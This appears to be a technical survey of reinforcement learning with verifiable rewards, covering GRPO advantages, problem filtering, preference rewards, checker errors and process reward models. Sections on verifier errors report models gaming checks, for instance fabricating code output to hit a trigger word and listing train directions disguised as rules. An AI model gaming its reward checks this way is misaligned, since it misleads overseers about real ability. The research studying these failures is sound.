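When all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, even if the solutions differ in quality. (Software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) A rare success gets a large advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives lopsided groups more weight. Measured by the total size of the advantages, a group with one right rollout has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group, compared with 44% without the division.

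A problem is therefore useful only if the current policy sometimes solves it and sometimes doesn't. With a pass rate of p, the chance that eight rollouts include both a pass and a fail is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when it is 0.1, and 8% when it is 0.01. Sampling 64 rollouts instead of eight raises the last figure to 47% but takes about eight times the compute.

In Verma's first serious run, the model never solved the task, and the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. But long stretches of zeros can also be normal. In a later run, with a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, 70% of steps had zero reward and zero loss. Verma nearly stopped the run before finding that the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps. The average reward alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so Verma recommends also logging the share of groups in which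 every answer is correct and the share in which every answer is wrong.

Zhou and colleagues found that groups with no correct rollouts were common early in training, and that groups with no incorrect ones became more common as the policy improved. Such groups made up 43–47% of all groups on average in the runs that used them.

Developers deal with this by filtering. Before training, they can sample several rollouts per problem from the model they plan to train and drop problems that it always solves or never solves. During training, a variant of GRPO called DAPO keeps a group only if it contains at least one right and one wrong rollout. This fills each batch with useful groups, but the developer still has to generate the discarded ones. Zhou and colleagues' check-only run generated about 908 responses per update, twice as many as a run that used every group.

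Filtering before training relies on a few samples, which give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. If the true rate is 5%, eight rollouts will all fail about two-thirds of the time, and the filter will drop a problem that could have become useful. The estimate also goes out of date. Li and colleagues note that difficulty depends on the model, so the same problem can be too hard for one model, useful for another and already mastered by a third. They want datasets to report which model produced the pass rates, the number of rollouts, the sampling temperature and the date.

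When nearly every problem is too hard, filtering leaves little to train on. Verma had this trouble with a search agent whose queries were all malformed. After a short round of imitation training on a few hundred good examples, some attempts passed and reinforcement learning could begin. Partial credit is another option because it can give two wrong answers different rewards, but Verma warns that it also gives the model more ways to raise its score without solving more problems.

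### A condition on one response or a relation between two

Suppose the policy solves the cosine problem in a new way, by noting that cosine has the same value at θ and at 720° − θ, and that 720 − 568 = 152. The answer check passes this solution immediately, since it tests each response on its own. A stored preference pair only compares two older solutions, so a developer would need a reward model to predict a score for the new one.

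The difference is clearest when both methods grade the same two solutions. The GRPO column treats them as a group of two.

| Final answers | Check | GRPO advantages | Preference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 and 152 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | the solution the reader likes better, perhaps for its clarity |
| 28 and 28 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | the solution the reader likes better, though both are wrong |
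| 152 and 28 | 1 and 0 | +1 and −1 | probably the one ending in 152, if the reader spots the error |

The preference label produces a training signal in every row, which helps when two wrong solutions differ in merit, for instance when one has a single slip and the other is a guess. But unlike the check, the label can't show whether both solutions are right or both are wrong. GRPO's update doesn't use this distinction, though a developer needs it to measure pass rates and filter problems.

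The number of evaluations also grows faster with pairwise comparison than with answer checks. Eight rollouts need eight checks, but comparing every pair takes 28 judgments. Zhou and colleagues reduced this to 18 by comparing each new rollout only with the best, worst and median of those already judged.

A program can grade any number of responses, but only to problems with a reference answer it can compare them against, and this affects which problems developers collect. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, found that popular datasets for this training consist mostly of problems with numerical, multiple-choice or other short answers. They argue that the field favoured these problems because they are easy to grade automatically, although scientists often need to derive matrices, inequalities or piecewise functions. Their dataset contains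 248,000 problems with answers of these more complex kinds, and training on it requires a language model to judge whether an answer is equivalent to the reference.

### Direct comparisons

In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. They changed only the source of the reward. One run used an exact-match check against the reference answers, and another used an 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model. The remaining rewards came from an in-context reward model they developed, which reads a few example preference pairs and then scores responses by the standard those pairs illustrate. Here it read eight pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect solution to some other problem. They tested the trained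 models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward during training | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 37.2% |
| Exact-match check | 50.4% |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 51.4% |
| In-context reward model, stronger regularization | 50.2% |
| In-context reward model, weaker regularization | 53.8% |

The differences between the rewards are small. One percentage point is five of the 500 problems, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Each score is also the highest its run reached, on a single benchmark, and the gap between the in-context model's two settings is larger than the gap between its better setting and the check. The experiment is poor evidence that either reward model is better than a check, but it is more interesting as evidence that they are not much worse, since neither had the reference answers. Both were larger than the policy,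 though, and may have supplied mathematical knowledge that a model of the policy's size would lack.

Tao and colleagues made a similar comparison with two base models and with training problems whose answers were easy or hard for a program to check. Their reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, specializes in mathematics. They also tried a hybrid reward, in which the check first separates the right rollouts in a group from the wrong ones, and the reward model then ranks the rollouts within each set. In one setting, wrong rollouts score between −0.05 and 0.05 and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05. A right rollout therefore always scores higher than a wrong one, but a group whose rollouts are all right or all wrong still produces a signal. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks with easily checked answers.

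| Base model | Training problems | Reward model | Check | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | hard to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | mixed | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| OctoThinker-8B | easy to check | 38.1 | 37.6 | 40.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B | hard to check | 35.4 | 34.6 | 41.0 |
| OctoThinker-8B | mixed | 35.6 | 35.4 | 40.2 |

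On Qwen, training with the check scores about two points higher than training with the reward model when the training answers are easy to check. When they are hard to check, it scores almost eight points lower and leaves Qwen slightly below its starting score of 48.2, probably in part because the check rejects many correct answers. On OctoThinker the two methods are within a point of each other. The hybrid scores highest in every row. These results are little evidence about human taste, because reward models for mathematics are mostly trained on problems with checkable answers, so the comparison is between an exact but rigid test of correctness and a flexible prediction of it.

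The best result for preferences comes from Zhou and colleagues, who trained an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral. A judge compared pairs of solutions to the same problem, considering the reasoning as well as the answer, and a Bradley–Terry model converted its choices into rewards. Across six benchmarks in mathematics, science and code, the model averaged 46.3 after training with the answer check alone and 51.6 with pairwise comparisons alone. It averaged 53.9 when the trainer used the check for groups with both right and wrong answers, and comparisons for groups that were all right or all wrong.

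Asking the judge to score each solution separately, without the check, gave only 47.3. So a capable judge wasn't enough by itself, and the comparisons seem to have mattered. The judge marked down solutions with gaps in their logic when every answer in a group was right, and preferred organized attempts to unsupported guesses when every answer was wrong. But the main judge had 685 billion parameters, over 80 times as many as the policy, and the smaller judges the researchers tried were also much larger than the policy. Part of the gain may come from knowledge passing from a large model to a small one, which an answer check can't provide.

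### Converting checks into pairs and pairs into checks

In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) made preference pairs for questions with known answers. They sampled several responses from two Qwen models, ran a rule-based check, and labelled a correct response as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. They dropped any question that didn't have both kinds of response. A useful GRPO group also needs both. Eight rollouts with k correct ones contain k × (8 − k) correct–incorrect pairs, which gives 12 pairs when two are correct, 16 when four are, and none when all or none are.

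Pairs made this way avoid the main problem in Zhao, Dai and Awasthi's theorem, which is that a label doesn't show how much a response is worth. A right response is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so every pair has the same known gap. In their three-query example, suppose a utility of at least 0.9 counts as a pass. Backtracking passes on all three queries, the direct strategy on two and guessing on one. Over all the right–wrong pairs, wins minus losses are 3 for backtracking, 0 for direct and −3 for guessing. These pairs therefore rank backtracking first, in line with the number of passes, whereas ordinary preferences rank the direct strategy first. For any set of pass–fail verdicts, ranking by wins minus losses matches ranking by passes if the developer includes every right–wrong pair.

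The new pairs leave out groups in which every answer was right or every answer was wrong, so unlike the check's results, they don't show how often the model succeeds.

In the other direction, a trainer can treat a preference label as the reference answer to a question. A language model acting as judge reads a prompt and two responses, reasons about them, and names the better one. The trainer gives it a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the recorded label and 0 otherwise, then applies GRPO or a similar method. The program's comparison is exact, but a pass shows only that the judge agreed with whoever made the label. A judge that guesses at random also passes half the time, so its groups of sampled verdicts nearly always contain both passes and failures, and its updates are mostly noise.

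Sun and colleagues found another weakness in judges, which often chose the wrong response to problems they could solve themselves. The failure rate ranged from 14.9% to 35.2% across the models tested. To address this, they had the judge solve each problem before comparing the responses, and gave it half a point for a correct solution and half for a correct verdict. On tasks without a reference answer, a separate reward model graded the judge's attempt. With 20,000 training pairs, the judges' average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from about 67% to 72.7%.

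Aggarwal and colleagues used verifiable rewards to train a language model as a judge of this kind, then used the judge to train another model, the policy. The judge compared several of the policy's responses at a time, and its judgments served as the policy's reward. The researchers report that this method outperformed both conventional reward models and rule-based checks on mathematics and physics problems, and that it also worked on instruction-following tasks that have no answer check.

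## What happens when the check is wrong?

A check can pass a wrong response (a false positive) or fail a right one (a false negative). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these errors and concludes that the harm depends less on how often a check errs than on whether the policy can learn to produce the wrong responses that it passes. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so most of the evidence comes from one family of models.

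### How random errors shrink the signal

Let ρ+ be the share of wrong responses that the check passes, and ρ− the share of right responses that it fails. Suppose the errors are random, so that the chance of one depends only on whether the response is right. Then

average reward of a right response = 1 − ρ−

average reward of a wrong response = ρ+

difference = J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

A perfect check has a J of 1, and a coin flip has a J of 0. If a share c of the responses is right, the average reward is ρ+ + Jc. A right response is J(1 − c) above the average, and a wrong one is Jc below it. Both differences are J times what a perfect check would give.

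Gupta and Joshi quote error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500 for a rule-based checker and for a language model acting as judge. The last two columns of the table below apply those rates to the earlier group of eight solutions to the cosine problem, two of which are correct.

| Check | ρ+ | ρ− | J | Right solution minus mean | Wrong solution minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
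| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | +0.67 | −0.22 |
| Language-model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | +0.38 | −0.13 |

If a quarter of the responses were correct, more than half of those the judge passed would be wrong. Training on its verdicts would still move the model toward correct responses on average, because a correct response is more likely to pass than a wrong one.

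GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors change. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average gap in advantage between right and wrong responses is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. In the example, the gap is about 2.31 for a perfect check, 2.15 for the rule checker and 1.01 for the judge. They use this gap to model how the probability w of a wrong response changes during training:

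rate of change of w = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

Here η is the learning rate. Only J can change the sign of the right-hand side. If J is positive, w falls toward zero. If J is zero, w has no tendency to move either way, and if J is negative, w rises until the policy is always wrong. So as long as J is positive, errors affect how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial noise, accuracy switched from rising to falling at about J = 0.

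Slower learning can still leave more errors when training ends. In the paper's model, with a perfect check, w eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, so ten times as much training leaves a hundredth of the errors. With any false negatives, w shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and the same increase leaves a tenth. This is because a perfect check gives a rare wrong response a very large negative advantage, while false negatives keep the standard deviation up and so make that advantage smaller. In the experiments, which had a fixed length, runs with a J of 0.3 scored 16.0 when most of the check's errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

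### Where the errors come from

When answer checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject right answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based mathematics checkers passed were right, but the checkers passed only 86–93% of the right answers. On general science questions, they passed 35–58% of the right answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested four configurations of common checkers on rewritten reference answers that were certain to be equivalent to the originals. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, and spaces and punctuation caused most of the failures in one configuration.

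The same audit found that one checker gives false positives on large answers because it allows a small relative error. It rejects an answer that is off by one when the reference answer is below 10,000 but accepts it when the reference is larger. For example, it would reject 153 for the cosine problem but accept 15,201 in place of 15,200.

The reference answer can also be wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found errors in 372 of the 600 training examples it reviewed from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries.

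Test suites mostly err in the other direction, accepting wrong code because a few tests can't cover every input. Expanding the tests in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, 80-fold lowered models' measured pass rates by up to 19–29%. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, an automated search found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests. Having a model write more tests doesn't necessarily help. In the same audit, 61.9% of model-written replacement tests were defective and rejected the reference repair.

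A faulty formal statement can cause both kinds of error. Lean's cosine function takes radians. Suppose a translator of the cosine problem forgets to convert from degrees. No whole number n from 0 to 180 satisfies cos n = cos 568 in radians, so the claim that 152 is a solution becomes false, and Lean would reject every attempt to prove it. The claim that any solution must equal 152 becomes vacuously true, because there are no solutions, and the same claim about 28 becomes true as well. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, including vacuous and unprovable statements.

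Language-model judges usually err by passing wrong responses, and some pass responses with no real content. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, the reward model in Tao and colleagues' comparison, which passed only 2.0% of wrong responses but failed 39.2% of right ones on one set of test cases.

All these rates depend on what the check is meant to verify. If a developer also wants sound reasoning, a right answer reached by faulty steps counts as a false positive.

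### Training through random flips

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed 40% of the rewards in mathematics training, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when trained on clean rewards.

Lv and colleagues also trained the model on a reward for stock reasoning phrases, with no check of the answer, and it again scored above 70%. Much of the improvement in both runs probably came from bringing out abilities the model already had, so the first run is weaker evidence of tolerance to wrong rewards than it appears. Llama-3.1-8B did much worse, and collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although rewards with that error rate have a J of 0.4, which should only slow learning.

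Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with about three tests each. They reversed the results of whole groups of rollouts at random. Reversing a group reverses the sign of all its advantages, so if this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p) · A + p · (−A) = (1 − 2p) · A

With noise p at 20% or less, the average score late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean run's 89.0%. At 30%, it was 2 points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

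The same error rate did more damage when the errors were scattered. At 10% noise, the best score was 89.1% with whole groups reversed, 86.4% with single rollouts reversed and 85.4% with single test results reversed, compared with 90.0% for clean training. Most settings had only two runs, but GRPO's formula may explain the difference. If all eight solutions in a group are correct, reversing the whole group makes them all fails, so every advantage is still zero. Reversing only one result gives that correct solution an advantage of −2.65.

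### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Random errors give the policy nothing to learn because they don't depend on what it writes, but real checks often err in consistent ways. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an otherwise perfect check of sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained one Qwen model and one OLMo model, and measured both true accuracy and the faulty reward.

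Consistent false negatives only delayed learning. In the most extreme case, the check marked every right answer wrong if a language detector classified it as English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, the OLMo model learned to write answers that the detector misclassified, and both then learned arithmetic.

Consistent false positives did lasting damage. In one version, the check passed any response containing a chosen word. The OLMo model's accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% after clean training. The model trained with "Certainly" mostly opened with the word and then did the sum properly. The model trained with "python" wrote code and made up the output, because it could not run the code.

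To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define an error's conditional advantage as the average true advantage of the responses that trigger it. In the cosine group, right solutions have an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If two right solutions and one wrong one contain the trigger, the error's conditional advantage is +0.96. If three wrong solutions contain it, the conditional advantage is −0.58. In their experiments, triggers that were common at the start led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and usually led to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they did much harm.

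A check's error rate before training doesn't show how much its errors will harm training. When the check accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct sum, accuracy reached a plateau. When it accepted them on only one side, it passed fewer wrong answers at the start but training went worse, apparently because the reward pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The extra point for a bullet list in the earlier reward-model example is the same kind of error, since a policy can learn to write more lists.

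### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, while Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a shortcut that models found in an existing type of check. Each task describes several trains, including which ones go east, and the model has to write a general rule that explains the directions.

In the simplest example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. Some models instead listed the direction of each train. The check only tested whether the output gave the right directions for the trains in the task, so the list passed.

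Helff and colleagues exposed the shortcut by renaming the trains and cars while leaving colours and other properties alone. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names doesn't. They counted an output as a shortcut if it passed on the original task and failed on the renamed one. The test needs only the model's output, so it works on commercial models whose weights and full reasoning are private.

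The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had been trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, took the shortcut, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never did. Together, the models took it 40 times in the ten easier levels and 458 times in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini never took it at low reasoning effort, but did so 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. Some outputs disguised the list as a rule.

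These models differ in many ways besides their training method, so the comparison can't establish the cause. Helff and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of the same base model and changed only the check. With the original check, the reward began to exceed performance on renamed tasks midway through training, and the gap kept growing. With a check that used renamed objects, the gap stayed near zero. All the tasks were train puzzles, and the remedy depends on a special property of these puzzles, which is that renaming the objects doesn't change the correct rule.

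### When leaky tests do little harm

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) looked for the same kind of damage from ordinary gaps in test suites and found very little. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the design and main analyses before collecting the data. In two sets of runs, Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same 250 MBPP problems. One set used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other replaced them with about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem.

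After 400 steps, the model trained on the larger test suites was only 0.20 percentage points ahead on new problems. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its lead was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained on them showed no matching loss of ability.

Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite, and found that 47.6% were wrong. In most of the others, the larger suite was at fault or the verdict was less clear.

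These errors probably did so little harm because they had little in common. Randomness can't explain it, since the same wrong program passes every time. In the largest category of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and Zhang found no sign of a deliberate trick. Rewarding a mistake on one problem therefore gave the model little it could use on another, whereas listing directions works on every train puzzle. The share of wrongly passed programs was already at its long-run level in the first steps and didn't grow, even in a run twice as long. Zhang repeated the main measurements with two other small models, but larger models or models trained for longer could still find a shared weakness.

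### What the training record leaves out

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse when accepted errors grow. Let p be the share of responses that pass and q the share of those passes that are wrong. If the check never rejects a right response, the share of right responses is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 30% to 60%. The average reward has gone up by 30 points, but the share of right responses has fallen from 35% to 32%. In general, correctness falls when

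p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

Two effects determine whether q grows. First, accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of passes, so training pushes harder toward them when they are more common. Second, learning to write right responses also changes the probability of accepted errors. This makes q grow if the changes that favour right responses over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more, and shrink if those changes work against accepted errors strongly enough.

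Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect accepted errors from the training record alone. Two cases can have the same prompts, policy and check, even though every response that passes is right in one case and some are wrong in the other. The check returns the same verdicts in both, so the policy gets the same updates and the records have the same distribution. More logging or a better monitor can't tell the cases apart. The proof covers monitors that have no outside information about correctness. A person who can do trigonometry has such information, and can tell that 28 is wrong even if the check passes it.

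One experiment illustrated the problem by training a small language model to replace a series of digits according to given rules, with a check that covered only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right final digits but errors earlier on. Before reinforcement learning, the model had trained on examples that included copied hints. By the end of reinforcement learning, the check passed 99.4% of its responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

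### Good enough or destructive?

Zhu and Kang reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Lv and colleagues and from Plesner and colleagues. They began with a dataset from an earlier study that had reported good results from training on entirely wrong reference answers. Those answers were supposed to be a model's own mistakes, but 16.4% of them were correct. Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on clean data, and did no better than one rewarded just for putting an answer in the required box.

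Gupta and Joshi reconcile the two sides by pointing out that they studied different types of error. One side reversed rewards at random, while the other used wrong answers that the policy already tended to give. Applying the formula for J to a single problem shows why the difference matters. Suppose the stored answer to the cosine problem is 28. Every right solution then fails, so ρ− is 1 and J equals −ρ+. If the policy often answers 28, J is well below zero for that problem and training reinforces the mistake.

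This explains a good deal, but with moderate noise the two sides' results are closer than their titles suggest. When half the reference answers were wrong, Zhu and Kang's models scored a little over 3 points lower on MATH-500 than models trained on clean data. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3–4 points when 40% of rewards were reversed. The two sides disagree about whether a loss of this size shows robustness or damage.

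MATH-500 is also a poor test of Qwen models. Given the first 60% of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, which suggests that the Qwen model's training data included many of the problems. In another study, even random rewards raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Zhu and Kang's case is stronger because they found similar losses on competition problems, some published after the model's release. They also trained five models on the 600 BIRD examples, and the original examples, which contained human errors, gave 5–12% lower accuracy than the corrected ones.

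The type of error doesn't determine how much random noise lowers accuracy either. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, small Qwen models learned grade-school mathematics with artificial false positives and false negatives, and sampling many more rollouts per problem didn't close the gap with clean training. In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), randomly flipping rewards lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model and setting. Those runs had a fixed length and a KL penalty. When errors weaken the reward signal, the penalty still pulls the model toward its original state just as strongly, so training can settle at a lower accuracy, and training longer won't necessarily help.

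### Repairing the check

If the error rates are known, a trainer can correct the rewards by subtracting ρ+ and dividing by J. For the language-model judge measured on MATH-500, a pass becomes +1.32 and a fail becomes −0.67. Right responses then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect check. GRPO's normalization would cancel this correction, so the trainer has to apply it after normalizing. The correction also amplifies chance variation when J is small. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates the error rates from a small set of labelled examples. On one programming benchmark, its correction raised accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% for one model and from 8.6% to 8.7% for another. The method assumes that all wrong responses are equally likely to pass. Zhu and Kang found that a related correction didn't help when the reference answers were wrong.

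Another option is to run a second, more flexible checker on the answers that a rule rejects. TinyV does this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It improved results by 2.6–2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. It can recover right answers, but it can also introduce false positives, and Gupta and Joshi note that the TinyV paper doesn't report how many.

Developers can also look for errors in a checker before training. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) used fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many altered inputs to see where it fails. Ray deliberately wrote a loose mathematics checker, which passed 83% of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23%, and stricter number matching cut it to zero. The zero applies only to the kinds of error Ray thought to generate.

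Stricter checks can also reject more right answers. Ray compared two existing checkers on 100 responses, 40 of them right. The stricter one accepted all 40 right answers and none of the ten wrong answers that the other accepted, but it could read only 76 of the responses, while the other could read 90. On a more varied set, it would probably reject some right answers because it couldn't read their format.

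For code, Zhang's audit helps developers decide which tests to repair first, and it takes little compute. It samples 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counts how many pass the original tests but fail a larger suite. Problems with higher counts tended to have more wrong programs rewarded in later training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. However, the audit needs a better test suite for comparison, and a developer who already has one for every problem could train on those suites instead.

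During training, a developer can check a sample of the answers that passed by other means. Moya and colleagues did this in their digit task and used the results to steer each update away from wrong answers that the check had accepted, without slowing the rise in the pass rate. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every passing answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. Their audits were always right, which is easy to arrange for digit replacement but not for a long proof or a large program.

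Egashira and colleagues instead replaced the faulty check with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using it every ten steps turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to give right answers alongside it.

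## How is the first faulty step found and labelled?

An answer check passes any solution to the cosine problem that ends in 152, even if the reasoning is faulty. To see how often models reach right answers through faulty reasoning, Zheng and colleagues collected solutions from twelve open models for ProcessBench and asked experts to find the first fault in each. Among solutions with right final answers, the experts found a fault in 3.5% for GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 18.8% for MATH. The share was 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, which both contain harder competition problems.

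The models date from 2024. The experts counted a missing justification as a fault, so some of these solutions contain gaps rather than false statements. Even so, a right answer to an Olympiad problem was weak evidence that one of these models had reasoned soundly.

### Where the labels stop

Annotators usually stop at the first fault because later steps can follow validly from a false premise, as step 3 of the Qwen solution does. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives two further reasons. Stopping there makes process supervision easier to compare with outcome supervision, since the only extra information is the location of the mistake. It also adds little work, because an annotator who has no final answer to compare must find a mistake anyway to show that a solution is wrong.

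The label depends on where each step of the solution begins and ends. If steps 1 and 2 of the Qwen solution were a single step, the correct subtraction would be part of the faulty step and the label would change from 2 to 1. Models put paragraph breaks in different places, so Zheng and colleagues removed all the breaks and had a language model insert new ones at more consistent points.

### From a label to a loss

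A process reward model (PRM) reads the problem and the steps so far, and after each step it gives a probability r that the step is sound. Developers usually build it from a language model, either by adding a small output layer or by training the model to produce a label token. For the Qwen solution, whose label is 2, the loss is

loss = −log r₀ − log r₁ − log(1 − r₂)

If the PRM gives these steps probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30, the loss is 0.05 + 0.11 + 0.36, or about 0.51. If it gave the false rule in step 2 a probability of 0.90 instead, the loss would be 2.46. Steps 3 and 4 don't affect the loss. For a solution with no fault, the loss is the sum of −log r over all the steps.

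An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained on less information. In Lightman and colleagues' version, the target is 0 after every token of the Qwen solution, including the tokens of the two sound steps.

The probability that the first fault is in step 2 is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70, or 60%, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses this interpretation of the loss to define its training objective. The probability that a solution has no fault is the product of all its step probabilities, and Lightman and colleagues use this product to score a complete solution.

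### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI built PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. The labellers could see each problem's final answer but not a worked solution, because it might have biased them toward one method.

The labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The paper's main text describes neutral steps as ambiguous, for example because they are subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. But in its account of the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, a positive step also makes progress, and every other step is negative. Under these instructions, a second reminder that cosine repeats every 360° would be neutral. The labels therefore record progress as well as correctness, and developers have to decide how to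 treat neutral steps. Zheng and colleagues counted them as positive when they trained their own PRM on the dataset.

To choose most of the solutions for labelling, Lightman and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem in the main phase of the project, kept those with wrong final answers, and selected the ones that their current PRM scored highest. The PRM must have scored at least one step wrongly in each of these solutions, so training on the labels was likely to improve it. The researchers then retrained the PRM and repeated the process, for ten rounds in total.

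In a smaller simulation, where a large PRM replaced the human labellers, choosing convincing solutions, most of them wrong, was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. The drawback is that PRM800K probably contains few solutions that reach a right answer through a faulty step, which an answer check would miss.

Before the main phase, Lightman and colleagues required labellers to agree with them on at least 75% of 30 test problems. They kept testing the labellers afterwards and removed those whose work became too poor. The 75% threshold was a minimum for admission, so it doesn't give the dataset's error rate. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, nevertheless infer from it that up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong.

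ProcessBench gives better evidence of how hard the task is. Its annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics, but they hesitated so often on the harder problems that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth, and discarded the solution if no three chose the same step. This removed about 30% of the solutions and left 3,400.

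The first three experts often disagreed even on those 3,400 solutions. They agreed on 95.9% of the sound GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH ones. The discarded solutions probably included many of the hardest, so a model's score on ProcessBench may overstate how well it would do on solutions in general.

### Labels from sampled continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces the human reader with a language model called a completer. To label step 1 of the Qwen solution, the completer would receive the problem with steps 0 and 1 and write, say, eight different endings. A program would then compare each final answer with 152. If five were right, the soft label would be 0.625, the share of right answers. The hard label would be 1, because it is 0 only when all eight answers are wrong.

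This method needs a reference answer and a lot of computing power but no human labels. Wang, Li and colleagues used it to label the steps of about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 solutions to MATH problems.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the cost with an algorithm called OmegaPRM. It finds the first fault by binary search, on the assumption that some continuations succeed before the first fault and none succeed after it. On the Qwen solution, the search could go as follows:

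1. Sample eight continuations after step 2. All fail, so the first fault is in step 0, 1 or 2.
2. Sample eight continuations after step 1. Some succeed, so the first fault is in step 2.

The search takes 16 continuations, compared with 40 for testing all five steps. For a solution with M steps and k continuations per test, the number of continuations grows with k log M instead of kM.

OmegaPRM also saves the continuations and searches some of them for faults. It favours continuations that reach a wrong answer from a starting point where most others succeed. Luo and colleagues took this idea from PRM800K's use of convincing wrong solutions. With the same computing budget, they got 15 million labelled examples from OmegaPRM and 200,000 from testing every step. They trained on a random 1.5 million of the 15 million.

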